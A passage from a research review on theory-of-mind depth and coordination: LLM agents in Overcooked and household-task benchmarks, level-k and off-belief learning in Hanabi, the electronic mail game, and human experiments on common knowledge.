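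Mu and colleagues varied the ToM order of both agents, and their results in the A/B game clearly point to a mismatch between the two orders as the cause of the errors. In the last-choice version, a ToM-2 agent scored nothing with a ToM-0 partner, but the same agent scored full points with a ToM-1 partner, so it could evidently make the nested prediction.

In their Overcooked experiments, pairs of a ToM-0 and a ToM-1 agent took about 44 steps, while pairs of a ToM-1 and a ToM-2 agent took about 50, although both have aligned orders. The deeper pairs' results also varied about three times as much from run to run. Either occasional mistakes in a longer chain of predictions or over-reasoning would produce this pattern. The difference in steps is small compared with the gap between aligned and misaligned pairs.

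Zhang and colleagues' results are also consistent with a mismatch, since the third level hurt against one kind of opponent and helped against the other. A model that was generally bad at the third level should have done worse against both, but the differences are too small to rule out either explanation. Shao and colleagues did not vary the engineers' order, so their results cannot distinguish between the two.

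### Second-order beliefs in newer models

If these errors came mainly from poor nested prediction, they should become less common as models improve. Recent tests suggest that the better models no longer have much trouble with second-order beliefs themselves.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked models to create beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to believe the laptop is in the break room when it is at reception. The model can bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception. A second-order goal requires making one character believe something about what another believes.

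The older models succeeded less often with second-order goals than with first-order ones. The two seemed equally hard for the newer models and for the 40 people who did the same tasks. The newest models tested came out in 2025, so they are no longer the most capable.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini a set of psychological tests. They ran Claude both with and without a written chain of reasoning. On second-order false-belief stories, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake. In another test, with beliefs nested two to five deep, accuracy did not fall steadily with depth. All the errors came at the third level, and every model was right at the fourth and fifth. There were only a few questions at each level, and the models got the same ones wrong, so the wording of those questions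 may matter more than the level.

However, all the models failed both questions based on a much simpler kind of story. In one example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude recognised a classic false-belief test and answered that Adu would look on the chest. Presumably, the right answer is that he would see the flower on the suitcase as soon as he came back. The models overlooked what a person can see, and such a mistake would affect every higher order of reasoning built on it.

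de Haan and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason have become more reliable at finding the right answer, and have probably not acquired a new kind of theory of mind. With its chain of reasoning on, Claude coped better with the altered stories than without it, although both versions failed the one about the flower.

Smaller models still have trouble with second-order reasoning. Sivakumaran and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B questions about its partner during Overcooked, each with six possible answers. The model was right 55.3% of the time about the partner's next action and 53.0% about what the partner was trying to do, but only 41.7% about what the partner believed the model was trying to do. This second-order question was the hardest with all seven methods they compared.

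All these tests concern beliefs about facts or goals. In the A/B game, an agent also has to predict its partner's choice and respond to it, so a model that passes the tests may still choose badly in a coordination game.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two abilities directly. Teams of usually two or three language-model agents carried out household tasks in a simulated 3D home. Each agent could enter only certain rooms, had private information and could send a limited number of messages. For example, one agent might have to open a fridge while another needed to know that it was open. After each run, the researchers asked the agents what their teammates knew.

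Each task was first tried with all the private information revealed to every agent, and was kept only if the agents could complete it. Later failures were therefore unlikely to happen just because an agent could not find a room or move an object.

The benchmark has a standard set and a hard set. The table shows average success rates for the four models with complete runs.

| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: answering | Hard: acting | Hard: answering |
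|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard set, all seven models in the study succeeded far more often at answering (31.7–63.3%) than at acting (3.3–8.3%). No model completed any hard task in all three of its runs.

The way the researchers built the hard set exaggerates this gap. They used a coding agent to write tasks from examples, and 90% of the examples for the hard set were tasks that leading models had failed to complete. This selected for tasks that are hard to carry out, but not for questions that are hard to answer. The gap for these models depends on the task set. On the standard set, where 80% of the examples were failed tasks, the two Gemini models acted successfully more often than they answered correctly, and GPT-5.4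 did equally well at both.

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 of the failures and traced 37 to poor coordination of knowledge. In eight, an agent did its physical task but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know about it was informed. In seven, an agent held back a crucial fact, such as which cabinet to use, until it was too late. In four, agents wasted scarce messages, for instance by writing to someone they could not reach. Other agents kept asking a partner to act in a room that the partner could not enter.

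These errors can occur without a long chain of beliefs about beliefs. The agents did badly at every depth of nesting, and difficulty did not simply increase with depth. A higher order of theory of mind would not have helped an agent that had the right fact but sent it to the wrong partner.

Slater and colleagues made a similar comparison but got a different result for one model. For each task, they also wrote a story that ended in the same beliefs and asked the model questions about it. The table covers goals that included a false belief.

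| Model | Answered every question correctly | Created the beliefs by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |

GPT-5 was the weakest of the four at answering questions but by far the best at acting. People scored 54.8% at acting. In 74 of the 440 tasks, GPT-5 created the right beliefs but got a question about the matching story wrong. Slater and colleagues could not explain this, but suggest that models may find tasks easier when they have to act, because they are trained as agents.

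The two benchmarks also differ in how much control the model has. In Slater and colleagues' test, the model controls every character and the characters always do as they are told, so it can plan the whole sequence alone. *EnactToM* is closer to a coordination problem because each agent depends on what the others decide to do and say, so a plan that would work with obedient characters can fail.

### What a better prediction is worth

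Sivakumaran and colleagues measured how much an agent in Overcooked would gain from knowing its partner's reasoning. All agents in the main comparison ran on Qwen3-8B, and the scores are averages over three kitchens with 30 runs in each.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 94.7 |
| Prompt to reason about the partner | 96.4 |
| Training to write out the partner's reasoning | 97.6 |
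| Majority choice from three attempts | 98.7 |
| Adaptive agent | 98.9 |
| *ToM2Vec* | 106.7 |
| Access to the partner's actual thoughts | 117.7 |

An agent that knew its partner's thoughts gained 23 points. Prompting the agent to think about its partner added less than 2 points and made it slightly worse in one of the kitchens. The adaptive agent gained about 4 points, but an agent that made three attempts at each decision and took the majority choice did just as well without instructions about the partner. Some of the adaptive agent's advantage may therefore come from using the model several times per move.

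*ToM2Vec* gained 12 points by training the model to predict its partner's reasoning. During training, the partner runs on the same model and writes out its thoughts. The agent learns to use its own observations to produce ten vectors similar to the model's internal vectors from ten points along this text. In a real game, it produces these vectors before choosing an action. The training rewards only the match between the vectors, not the game score.

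The researchers used vectors because, they argue, a written prediction tends to settle on one account of the partner, whereas vectors can represent several possibilities at once. The agent that learned to write out its partner's reasoning gained only 3 points, which supports this argument. The basic ToM-k definition is limited in the same way as a written prediction because it predicts a single action.

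The agent in *ToM2Vec* learns to reproduce its partner's reasoning, however deep, without assuming an order k. The improvement therefore does not show that a higher order helps.

The 23-point gain from seeing the partner's actual thoughts doesn't show whether the errors came from weak prediction or mismatched orders either. An agent that can see its partner's intention and next action doesn't need to simulate the partner or guess its order, so seeing them removes both problems. To test the effect of mismatched orders separately, researchers could give a ToM-2 agent a correct simulation of a ToM-1 partner and then pair it with partners of different orders. Any failures that remained with a ToM-0 partner could not be due to a faulty simulation.

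General skill made a larger difference than any of these methods. In a smaller set of runs, a team of two plain Qwen3-8B agents averaged about 96 points. Replacing one of them with GPT-5.4 raised the average to 167, and *ToM2Vec* training for the remaining Qwen agent added another 17 points.

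## Training a hierarchy of policies in Hanabi

Mu and colleagues' agents work through the partner's reasoning again before every move. Researchers can instead do this work in advance by training one policy for each level, with the policy from the level below as its practice partner, so that the trained policy picks its moves directly. The main test of this idea is in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own.

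### What a hint conveys

The deck has five colours with ten cards each: three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In the two-player game, Ann and Ben each hold five cards, facing outwards. Together they build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they place, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points to all the partner's matching cards. Discarding a card recovers a token. The pair loses one of three lives when either player plays a card that does not fit, and a pair that loses all three "bombs out" and scores zero.

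Suppose the green stack stands at 2 and Ben tells Ann that her newest card is green. If she can see no green cards besides the two in the stack, hers is one of the remaining eight, only two of which are 3s. Taken literally, the hint leaves a 75% chance that playing the card would fail. But Ben can see the card, so if Ann assumes that he would not spend a hint token on a card she cannot play, she can conclude that it is a green 3 and play it.

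Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much players rely on such inferences. For each of 9,017 cards that people played in online games, they calculated the probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints. The actual failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than these probabilities predicted.

### Five levels on a random base

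In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained five levels of policies by reinforcement learning. Level 1 learned to play with a partner that chose legal moves at random, level 2 learned to play with level 1, and so on. This is strict level-k reasoning, so level 5 corresponds roughly to ToM-4. Each level trained for 24 hours, and the researchers repeated the whole process five times with different random seeds.

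The base policy is random to keep out arbitrary conventions. A random partner does not choose its hints to suit Ann's cards, so "green" tells her almost nothing except that the card is green. Fukushima and colleagues found that the hint does carry a tiny amount of extra information, because a legal hint has to match at least one card. A random partner also treats all five colours alike, and two developers who have never met could both start from it.

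Cui and colleagues trained one version of the hierarchy a level at a time, freezing each level before starting the next, and the other version with all five levels together. The table shows average scores with three kinds of partners: those at the same level from other runs, those one level below from the same run, and those one level below from other runs.

| Level | In turn: same level, other runs | In turn: level below, same run | In turn: level below, other runs | Together: same level, other runs | Together: level below, same run | Together: level below, other runs |
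|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 21.4 | 15.5 | 21.1 | 22.6 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 22.8 | 17.0 | 22.1 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

Scores rise with every level in every column, which is evidence against any general claim that depth does not help. When the levels were trained together, the second level added 11 points in same-level play and the third added 5, but the fourth and fifth added only about 1.5 combined.

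Part of the rise has little to do with reasoning about a partner. Level 1 practises with a partner that ruins nearly every game, so it has little chance to learn to play well. Later levels practise with better players and may simply get better at the game.

Being exactly one level apart also matters much less than in the A/B game. At levels 2 and 3, agents that trained together did better with strangers of their own level than with strangers one level below. At levels 4 and 5, they scored only 1 to 1.5 points lower with strangers of their own level. Hanabi players take turns and see each other's moves, so two agents that reason alike do not collide by making the same choice at once.

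### Overfitting to the level below

When the levels were trained one after another, level 5 averaged 22.8 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs. The share of games in which the pair bombed out, scoring zero, rose from 0.4% to 19.8%. The uncertainty on the second figure is 18 percentage points, so a few pairings probably bombed out very often and others hardly ever. The additional zero scores account for roughly three quarters of the drop in the average. When pairs from different runs did not bomb out, they still averaged about 21 points.

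This would not happen if every level were an exact best response and all runs started from the same random base, because every run would then produce the same level-4 agent. But trained networks only approximate best responses, and small habits differ between runs. Suppose one level-2 agent happens to say "red" more often when its partner's oldest card is playable. A level-3 agent that practises with this frozen partner for a day can learn to play its oldest card whenever it hears "red". In another run, "red" may come to mean something else, and each later level builds on the habits of the one before. The scores fit this account, with no sign of a gap between the familiar partner and the strangers at level 2, but a gap of more than 5 points at level 3.

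Cui and colleagues also examined the values that agents assigned to their options when the agents bombed out. In over 90% of cases, the agent gave a positive value to the play that lost the game and negative values to the safe options, discarding and hinting. These estimates make no sense, which suggests that unfamiliar partners had led the agent into situations it never encountered in training.

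A level-5 agent in this position correctly assumes its partner's level but still mispredicts its partner's actions. Knowing a partner's level is enough to predict its actions only if all agents at that level behave alike.

### Training all levels together

In the second version, all five levels start as untrained networks. After every 50 training steps, each level sends a copy of itself to a server and fetches the latest copy of the level below. Training all five levels takes one day instead of five, and the gap almost disappears. Level 5 scores 23.5 with its own level-4 partner and 23.2 with level-4 partners from other runs, and the share of games that end in bombing out rises from 0.4% to 0.6%.

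Cui and colleagues attribute this to the changing partner. A new network chooses actions almost at random and becomes more decisive as it learns. If an early version of the partner uses the hint "red" to mean that the oldest card is playable, and a later version uses it to mean that the newest card is playable, an agent that practises with both cannot rely on either meaning. It has to pay more attention to the hint's literal meaning. The agent also sees a wider range of situations, so a stranger is less likely to lead it into an unfamiliar one.

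They tested part of this explanation by training a separate network to guess hidden cards from the moves of level-1 agents. Its prediction error was 1.58 when the moves came from the final agent and 1.70 when they came from ten versions saved during training. The moves of a changing partner therefore reveal less about hidden cards.

### Mixed partners

Cui and colleagues also trained a cognitive hierarchy, in which each policy trains with partners from a mixture of lower levels. At level 5, about three quarters of the partners came from levels 1 and 2 and only 6% from level 4.

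Another agent, trained alongside the strict hierarchy, learned a best response to all its levels at once. Its mix of partners instead favored the higher levels, with about 37% from level 5, another 37% from level 4 and most of the rest from level 3.

The table shows how these agents perform with three unfamiliar partners and with agents from other runs. Colour Bot mostly signals playable cards by colour, and Rank Bot by number. Clone Bot imitates the moves in about 209,000 online games between people.

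| Agent | Other runs | Colour Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5, trained in turn | 17.2 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| Level 5, trained together | 22.1 | 17.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Level 5, cognitive hierarchy | 21.4 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 14.6 |
| Added best-response agent | 23.3 | 17.6 | 17.0 | 16.6 |

The cognitive hierarchy did worse than the strict hierarchy with every partner. Cui and colleagues point out that weak partners give unreliable hints and make hinting less worthwhile. A mixture like this suits a population with many shallow players, but no partner in the test played as badly as level 1.

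The best-response agent did best throughout, although its lead with Colour Bot is within the margin of error. Cui and colleagues suggest that it adapts to its partner during the game. But it responds to level 5 more than a third of the time, so it is partly a level 6 policy. They did not train an ordinary level 6 policy for comparison, so the gain could come from the variety of partners, the extra depth or both.

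### Separating the past from the future

Assuming that a partner plays randomly helps an agent interpret hints but is useless for planning, because such a partner would not act sensibly on anything it learns. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses different assumptions for interpretation and planning. Its level-1 agent interprets all past moves as if a random player had made them, but plans as if everyone will play well from now on. The level-2 agent interprets past moves as if the level-1 agent had made them, and each higher level likewise builds on the one below.

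A small game illustrates the difference. Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can end the game and earn 1 point, turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too. Bob then either guesses the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or passes for half a point. In self-play, some pairs learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so players from different pairs lose 10 points about half the time. At level 1, a policy trained with off-belief learning removes the barrier and earns 5 points with every partner.

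Agents from a cognitive hierarchy never found this solution. At level 1, Alice ended the game, because a random Bob would make no use of whatever she showed him. At higher levels, the agents instead used arbitrary light signals. The weights in the mixture may matter. If a level-2 Alice expected only level-1 partners, removing the barrier would be worth 5 points to her, because a level-1 Bob guesses correctly once he can see the animal. If she thought he was just as likely to be random, it would be worth about 0.1 points, and she would do better by ending the game.

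Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has exactly one solution in turn-based games, for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices. In a single round of the A/B game, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play and can settle on either outcome.

In Hanabi, the scores were as follows:

| Off-belief level | Other runs | Colour Bot | Rank Bot | Clone Bot |
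|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 18.7 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 23.7 | 20.7 | 15.6 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 23.8 | 21.8 | 14.5 | 16.8 |

Off-belief level 1 scores almost 21 points with unfamiliar partners without using any conventions. The hierarchy of Cui and colleagues needed three levels to reach that score, even when its levels were trained together, so much of the gain from its early levels probably came from learning to play competently. The off-belief levels give a better estimate of the value of reading more into a partner's moves, which is about 3 points with agents from other runs. Most of that gain comes at level 2.

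Cui and colleagues claimed that their best-response agent scored highest with Clone Bot, at 16.6. They list level 4 of off-belief learning at 16.0, but Hu and colleagues report 16.8 for it, so the two methods are about equal with this partner. Unlike the level-k method, off-belief learning needs a simulator that can replay the game from imagined hands.

### What the higher levels learn

Higher levels of off-belief learning do not score better with every partner. The score with Colour Bot keeps rising, but the score with Rank Bot peaks at level 2 and then falls by 1.5 points, a little over twice the standard error.

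In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) offer a likely reason. They measured the convention gap in the off-belief agents, including a fifth level that Hu and colleagues had trained but not published results for. The gap grew from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, and three quarters of the level-5 gap came from cards played immediately after a colour hint. Based on the hints' literal content, 41% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. To a first approximation, the higher levels learn one rule, that a colour hint marks a playable card. This rule works well with a partner that signals by colour but can mislead an agent whose partner signals by number.

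By the same measure, Fukushima and Puphal found that people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2 in situations that people and the policies handle in similar ways. People and the policies differed most in their use of hints meant to get the partner to play a card other than the one hinted. In 193 cases, people played a card that no hint had touched right after a colour hint about a different card. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 70% of these plays should have failed, but fewer than 6% did. Level 5 rarely attempts such plays. The human players come from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they did not have to work this convention out by reasoning more deeply. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that depth alone does not explain the difference.

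### Nested beliefs as an input

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) supplied nested beliefs directly to their agents. The depth-0 agent receives the probabilities of the cards in its own hand. The depth-1 agent also receives an estimate of what its partner believes. It calculates this estimate by assuming that it holds its most likely hand and working out what a partner who saw that hand could infer. The researchers also added a reward for hints that bring the partner's estimated beliefs closer to the truth.

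| Agent | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (Rainbow) | 20.6 | 18.7 | 18.0 | 15.3 |
| Depth 0 | 21.6 | 19.8 | 17.4 | 18.9 |
| Depth 1 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 18.5 |

Depth 1 clearly outperformed depth 0 only with four players. Nested beliefs alone did not improve on the standard agent, and helped only when combined with the reward for informative hints. When that reward was too large, performance fell sharply, probably because the agents spent their tokens describing each other's hands instead of building the stacks. Fuchs and colleagues tested the agents only in self-play, so the scores do not show whether nested beliefs would help with an unfamiliar partner.

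### Hanabi scores since 2025

The best cross-play no longer requires a hierarchy, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues used ordinary self-play with a larger bonus for keeping choices random during training, after which the agent always takes its most probable action. Raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, slightly above the 24.30 that their own version of off-belief learning reached at level 6. One run took over 40 hours, while training all six levels took over 240.

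The method probably works much as training all levels together does, because a partner that stays fairly random gives an agent less reason to rely on arbitrary signals. But Forkel and colleagues found limits when they tried it on their own versions of the game with the cat and the dog. When Alice lost 3 points for removing the barrier, a large enough bonus led her to remove it. When she lost 8, a bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary signals also made her give up on showing Bob the animal, because she could not count on him to guess correctly.

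Agents that play well with copies trained in other runs may still play badly with people. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested several methods with two kinds of human-like partner. The bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) learned from a large collection of human games, and Will-Hanabi follows a published set of human conventions.

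| Agent | Other runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a large randomness bonus | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid based on a program by GPT-6 Astra | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

Off-belief learning and high-randomness self-play scored almost the same when paired with agents from other training runs, but off-belief learning scored 8 points higher when paired with the bots trained on human games. Neither could follow Will-Hanabi's conventions.

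Language models had two hours to write each Hanabi-playing program. They could test it against itself or against partners they wrote, but had no access to programs from other runs. For the hybrid, Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network in self-play and rewarded it for agreeing with a program that followed the written conventions. This reward steers the network towards conventions that people use, which it plays more skilfully than the program can.

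Earlier language models did much worse at finding a common convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had them play the game with the cat and the dog. In one failed attempt, Gemini 3 Pro turned the light on for a cat, and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog. Each model had called its own reading the usual or natural one. In a reduced version of Hanabi, the models often failed because the receiver assumed every hinted card was meant to be played, while the partner giving hints did not follow that rule.

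## How limited depth can make agreement easier

The colour rule in Hanabi works only if each player can count on the other to use it. Knowing more about what the partner knows does not always make this safer. In a famous example from game theory, players who stop reasoning after a few steps do better than players who never stop.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who learn about their situation through unreliable messages. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) presents a version with two generals, here called Ann and Ben. The enemy is equally likely to be weak or strong, and only Ann finds out which. If the enemy is strong, a general who attacks loses 2 points whatever the other does. If the enemy is weak, the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first.

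| | Ben attacks | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Ann holds back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a general knows that the enemy is weak and believes the other general will attack with probability p. Attacking has an expected payoff of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 2/3.

When the enemy is weak, Ann's computer emails Ben's, and each computer then automatically confirms every message it receives. Each message gets lost with a small probability ε, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each general then sees only how many messages their own computer sent. With ε = 0.01, the exchange lasts 100 messages on average, so both generals usually know that the enemy is weak, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of layers.

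Even so, two perfectly rational generals never attack:

1. If Ann's computer has sent nothing, the enemy is strong, so she holds back.
2. If Ben's computer has sent nothing, either the enemy is strong or the first email got lost. The probability that the enemy is strong is 1/(1 + ε), or 99%, so he holds back.
3. If Ann's computer has sent one message, she knows that the enemy is weak, but either her message or Ben's reply got lost. His reply can get lost only if her message arrived, so the loss of her message is slightly more likely, at 1/(2 − ε), or 50.3%. In that case Ben holds back, by step 2. She therefore expects him to attack with a probability of at most 49.7%, which is too low, and holds back.
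4. If Ben's computer has sent one message, either his reply got lost or Ann's next message did. The chance that his reply got lost is again 50.3%, and in that case Ann holds back, by step 3. So he holds back too.

The same argument works for two or more messages. A more reliable network doesn't help, because 1/(2 − ε) never falls below one half. The generals always get nothing, although a joint attack on a weak enemy would give them 1 point each.

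The automatic confirmations are part of the problem. If Ann's computer sent a single email and Ben's was not set up to reply, she would not worry about a missing reply. She would be 99% sure that he had received the email, and attacking would be worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 points to her. The generals would have fewer layers of knowledge but a much better result.

*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* reaches a similar conclusion with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If messages rarely fail, the players can coordinate with only mutual knowledge, and the paper argues that how they communicate matters more than the number of layers of knowledge. But *Faulty Communication* finds that the problem in Rubinstein's set-up also arises with more realistic timing, and with more than two players if they never all meet at once.

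### Layers of knowledge and steps of reasoning

Suppose Ann's computer has sent two messages and Ben's has sent one. Both know that the enemy is weak, Ann knows that Ben knows, and Ben knows that Ann knows. But Ben cannot tell whether his confirmation arrived, so he does not know that Ann knows that he knows. Each further message adds one layer of knowledge, but the next layer is still missing. If the generals had common knowledge, which includes every layer, a joint attack would be an equilibrium, but for perfectly rational generals no finite number of layers is enough.

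These layers are nested beliefs about a fact, so their number is separate from the depth of a ToM-k policy. A ToM-2 general who receives 50 confirmations still works out only three choices.

The induction requires both layers and steps of reasoning. To extend it from one message count to the next, a general has to take another step of reasoning about what the other will do. If the generals stop after a few steps, they can't extend the induction to further message counts.

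### Generals who stop early

Strzalecki starts from a level-0 general who always attacks. The table shows what follows under strict level-k reasoning, and its last column gives the probability that two generals at the same level both attack a weak enemy when ε = 0.01.

| Level | Rough ToM order | Ann attacks once her computer has sent | Ben attacks once his computer has sent | Both attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
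| 1 | ToM-0 | 1 message | 1 message | 99.0% |
| 2 | ToM-1 | 2 messages | 1 message | 98.0% |
| 3 | ToM-2 | 2 messages | 2 messages | 97.0% |
| 11 | ToM-10 | 6 messages | 6 messages | 89.5% |
| 101 | ToM-100 | 51 messages | 51 messages | 36.2% |

At level 2, Ann still holds back after one message, because Ben may have heard nothing, and a level-1 Ben would then hold back. After two messages, she knows that he has heard from her. A level-1 Ben attacks in that case, so she attacks too, whereas under the full induction he would still hold back.

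Two generals at level k both attack with probability (1 − ε)^k, because each further level requires one more message to get through. Two ToM-2 generals therefore succeed 97% of the time, while two generals with no limit on their reasoning depth always fail. Reasoning at the same order does no harm here, unlike in the A/B game, because both generals want to choose the same action.

In strict level-k, the number of messages players need before they attack keeps growing with their depth of reasoning. Strzalecki's main result is that this growth stops if deep reasoners think it likely enough that their partner reasons much less deeply, as they do in a cognitive hierarchy. Everyone then attacks after a certain number of messages, however deeply they reason.

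For example, suppose players reason an average of τ = 1.5 steps and ε = 0.01. After one unanswered message, Ann expects Ben to attack with probability 0.497 + 0.503q, where q is her probability that he is at level 0 and attacks regardless. If Ann is at level 2, q is 0.4 and the total is 0.70, so she attacks. If she is at level 3, q falls to 0.28 and the total to 0.64, so she waits for a second message.

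Ben, however, attacks after one message at every level above zero. Even if he reasons very deeply, he thinks there is at least an 81% chance that Ann is at level 0, 1 or 2, where she attacks after one message. Ann can therefore be sure he will attack once her computer has sent two messages, so she never needs a third. Two very deep reasoners with these beliefs succeed 98% of the time.

Strzalecki also adds players who can reason without limit and who know how common such players are. As long as they make up less than a third of the population, everyone, including them, still attacks after enough messages. So the generals' beliefs about each other's limits matter more than the limits themselves. If a general could suddenly reason more deeply but kept the same beliefs about her partner, she would behave as before.

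The result also depends on the base level. A level-0 general who waits for any fixed number of messages before attacking would do just as well in the theory. But if level 0 tosses a coin, attacking a weak enemy is worth ½ − 1 = −0.5 points on average, so everyone above level 0 holds back, as in the stag hunt with a random base level. A random level 0 has to attack more than two thirds of the time for the generals to coordinate.

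### Attack games in the laboratory

Strzalecki cites an experiment reported by Colin Camerer in 2003, in which people played a version of the email game several times with changing partners. At first, hardly anyone held back, and nobody did after six or more messages. But over more rounds, they waited for more and more messages, until they needed more than the experiment allowed.

The early rounds fit the theory of limited depth well, but the later ones suggest that experience can destroy this kind of coordination. People may have learned to reason further, or to expect more caution from others. The results do not show which, although the theory suggests that deeper reasoning alone would not be enough to cause this change.

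Economists use similar games to model currency attacks and debt crises. *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning* (Kneeland, 2016) shows that models of limited depth predict the main experimental findings in these games. Players attack when their information passes a threshold, and they behave differently with public information than with private information. Equilibrium theory incorrectly predicts how public and private information affect behavior.

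### Messengers and loudspeakers

Thomas et al. (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, directly tested how knowledge about a partner's knowledge affects coordination. Participants played a butcher and a baker, who could each work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to make hot dogs together. Working together could pay more, but only if both chose it. The four experiments had 1,033 participants in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

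The researchers varied what a player knew about the chance to earn more:

- With private knowledge, the player knew about it but not whether the partner did.
- With secondary knowledge, the player also knew that the partner knew.
- With tertiary knowledge, the player knew in addition that the partner knew that the player knew.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced it to everyone.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Kyle Thomas says that about 15% of people chose to work together with private knowledge, about 50% with shared knowledge and about 85% with common knowledge. He gives a single figure for shared knowledge, so it does not show how much the tertiary level added to the secondary one.

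The results fit neither kind of general well. Someone who reasoned as in the email game would work alone at every finite level of knowledge, yet about half of the participants with shared knowledge took the risk of working together. An announcement over a loudspeaker was still much more effective than a few layers of knowledge.

A public announcement may lead people to coordinate directly, without any reasoning about what others know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, point out that even corals use the full moon to release their eggs and sperm at the same time.

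De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people infer nested beliefs from public events by giving 60 participants stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. When the characters witnessed an event together, such as a car crash in front of their garden, participants were on average 88% certain that Edward knew about it and 73% certain of a statement with six nested beliefs. Participants also saw a statement with 18 levels, far too long to follow. When the event was public, 63% agreed that such a belief was justified, compared with 23% when only one character knew that the other knew.

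The difference was larger in a second study, in which 57 people watched cartoons of a coffee spill in a library. When the characters had seen the spill together, 90% of participants accepted the 18-level belief, compared with 18% when the characters had seen it separately.

People therefore seem to recognise an event as public and conclude that any number of nested beliefs would be justified. They do not need to work through the beliefs one by one, so a limit on their depth of reasoning matters less. But when neither character knew that the other had seen the spill, participants were still 30–36% certain of nested beliefs that nothing supported. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake when they designed the study. The participants only judged what the characters believed, so the studies do not show that these inferences would lead them to coordinate.

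Private knowledge does not easily create the same effect. *The Paradox of Social Interaction* gives the example of someone who privately knows that another person is from New Zealand. He can assume that she knows the prime minister's name, but she cannot know that he assumes this. If she tells him where she is from, both can rely on that assumption.

*You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2013) found that two levels of mutual knowledge sometimes led to successful coordination more often than common knowledge, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. The study used a weak-link game, in which each player's payoff depends on the lowest choice in the group, and some players received advice to make the choice that was best for everyone. To create the two levels, the experimenters asked players to send the advice to their partner and told them when the partner had read it. For common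 knowledge, an experimenter read the advice aloud. Passing the advice on may have felt like a promise to follow it, which would explain the result without any reference to depth.

### Asking "what should we do?"

People can also coordinate without messages. In informal experiments published in 1960, Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not agreed on a place. The most common answer was Grand Central Station. An option that people tend to converge on without communicating is called a focal point.

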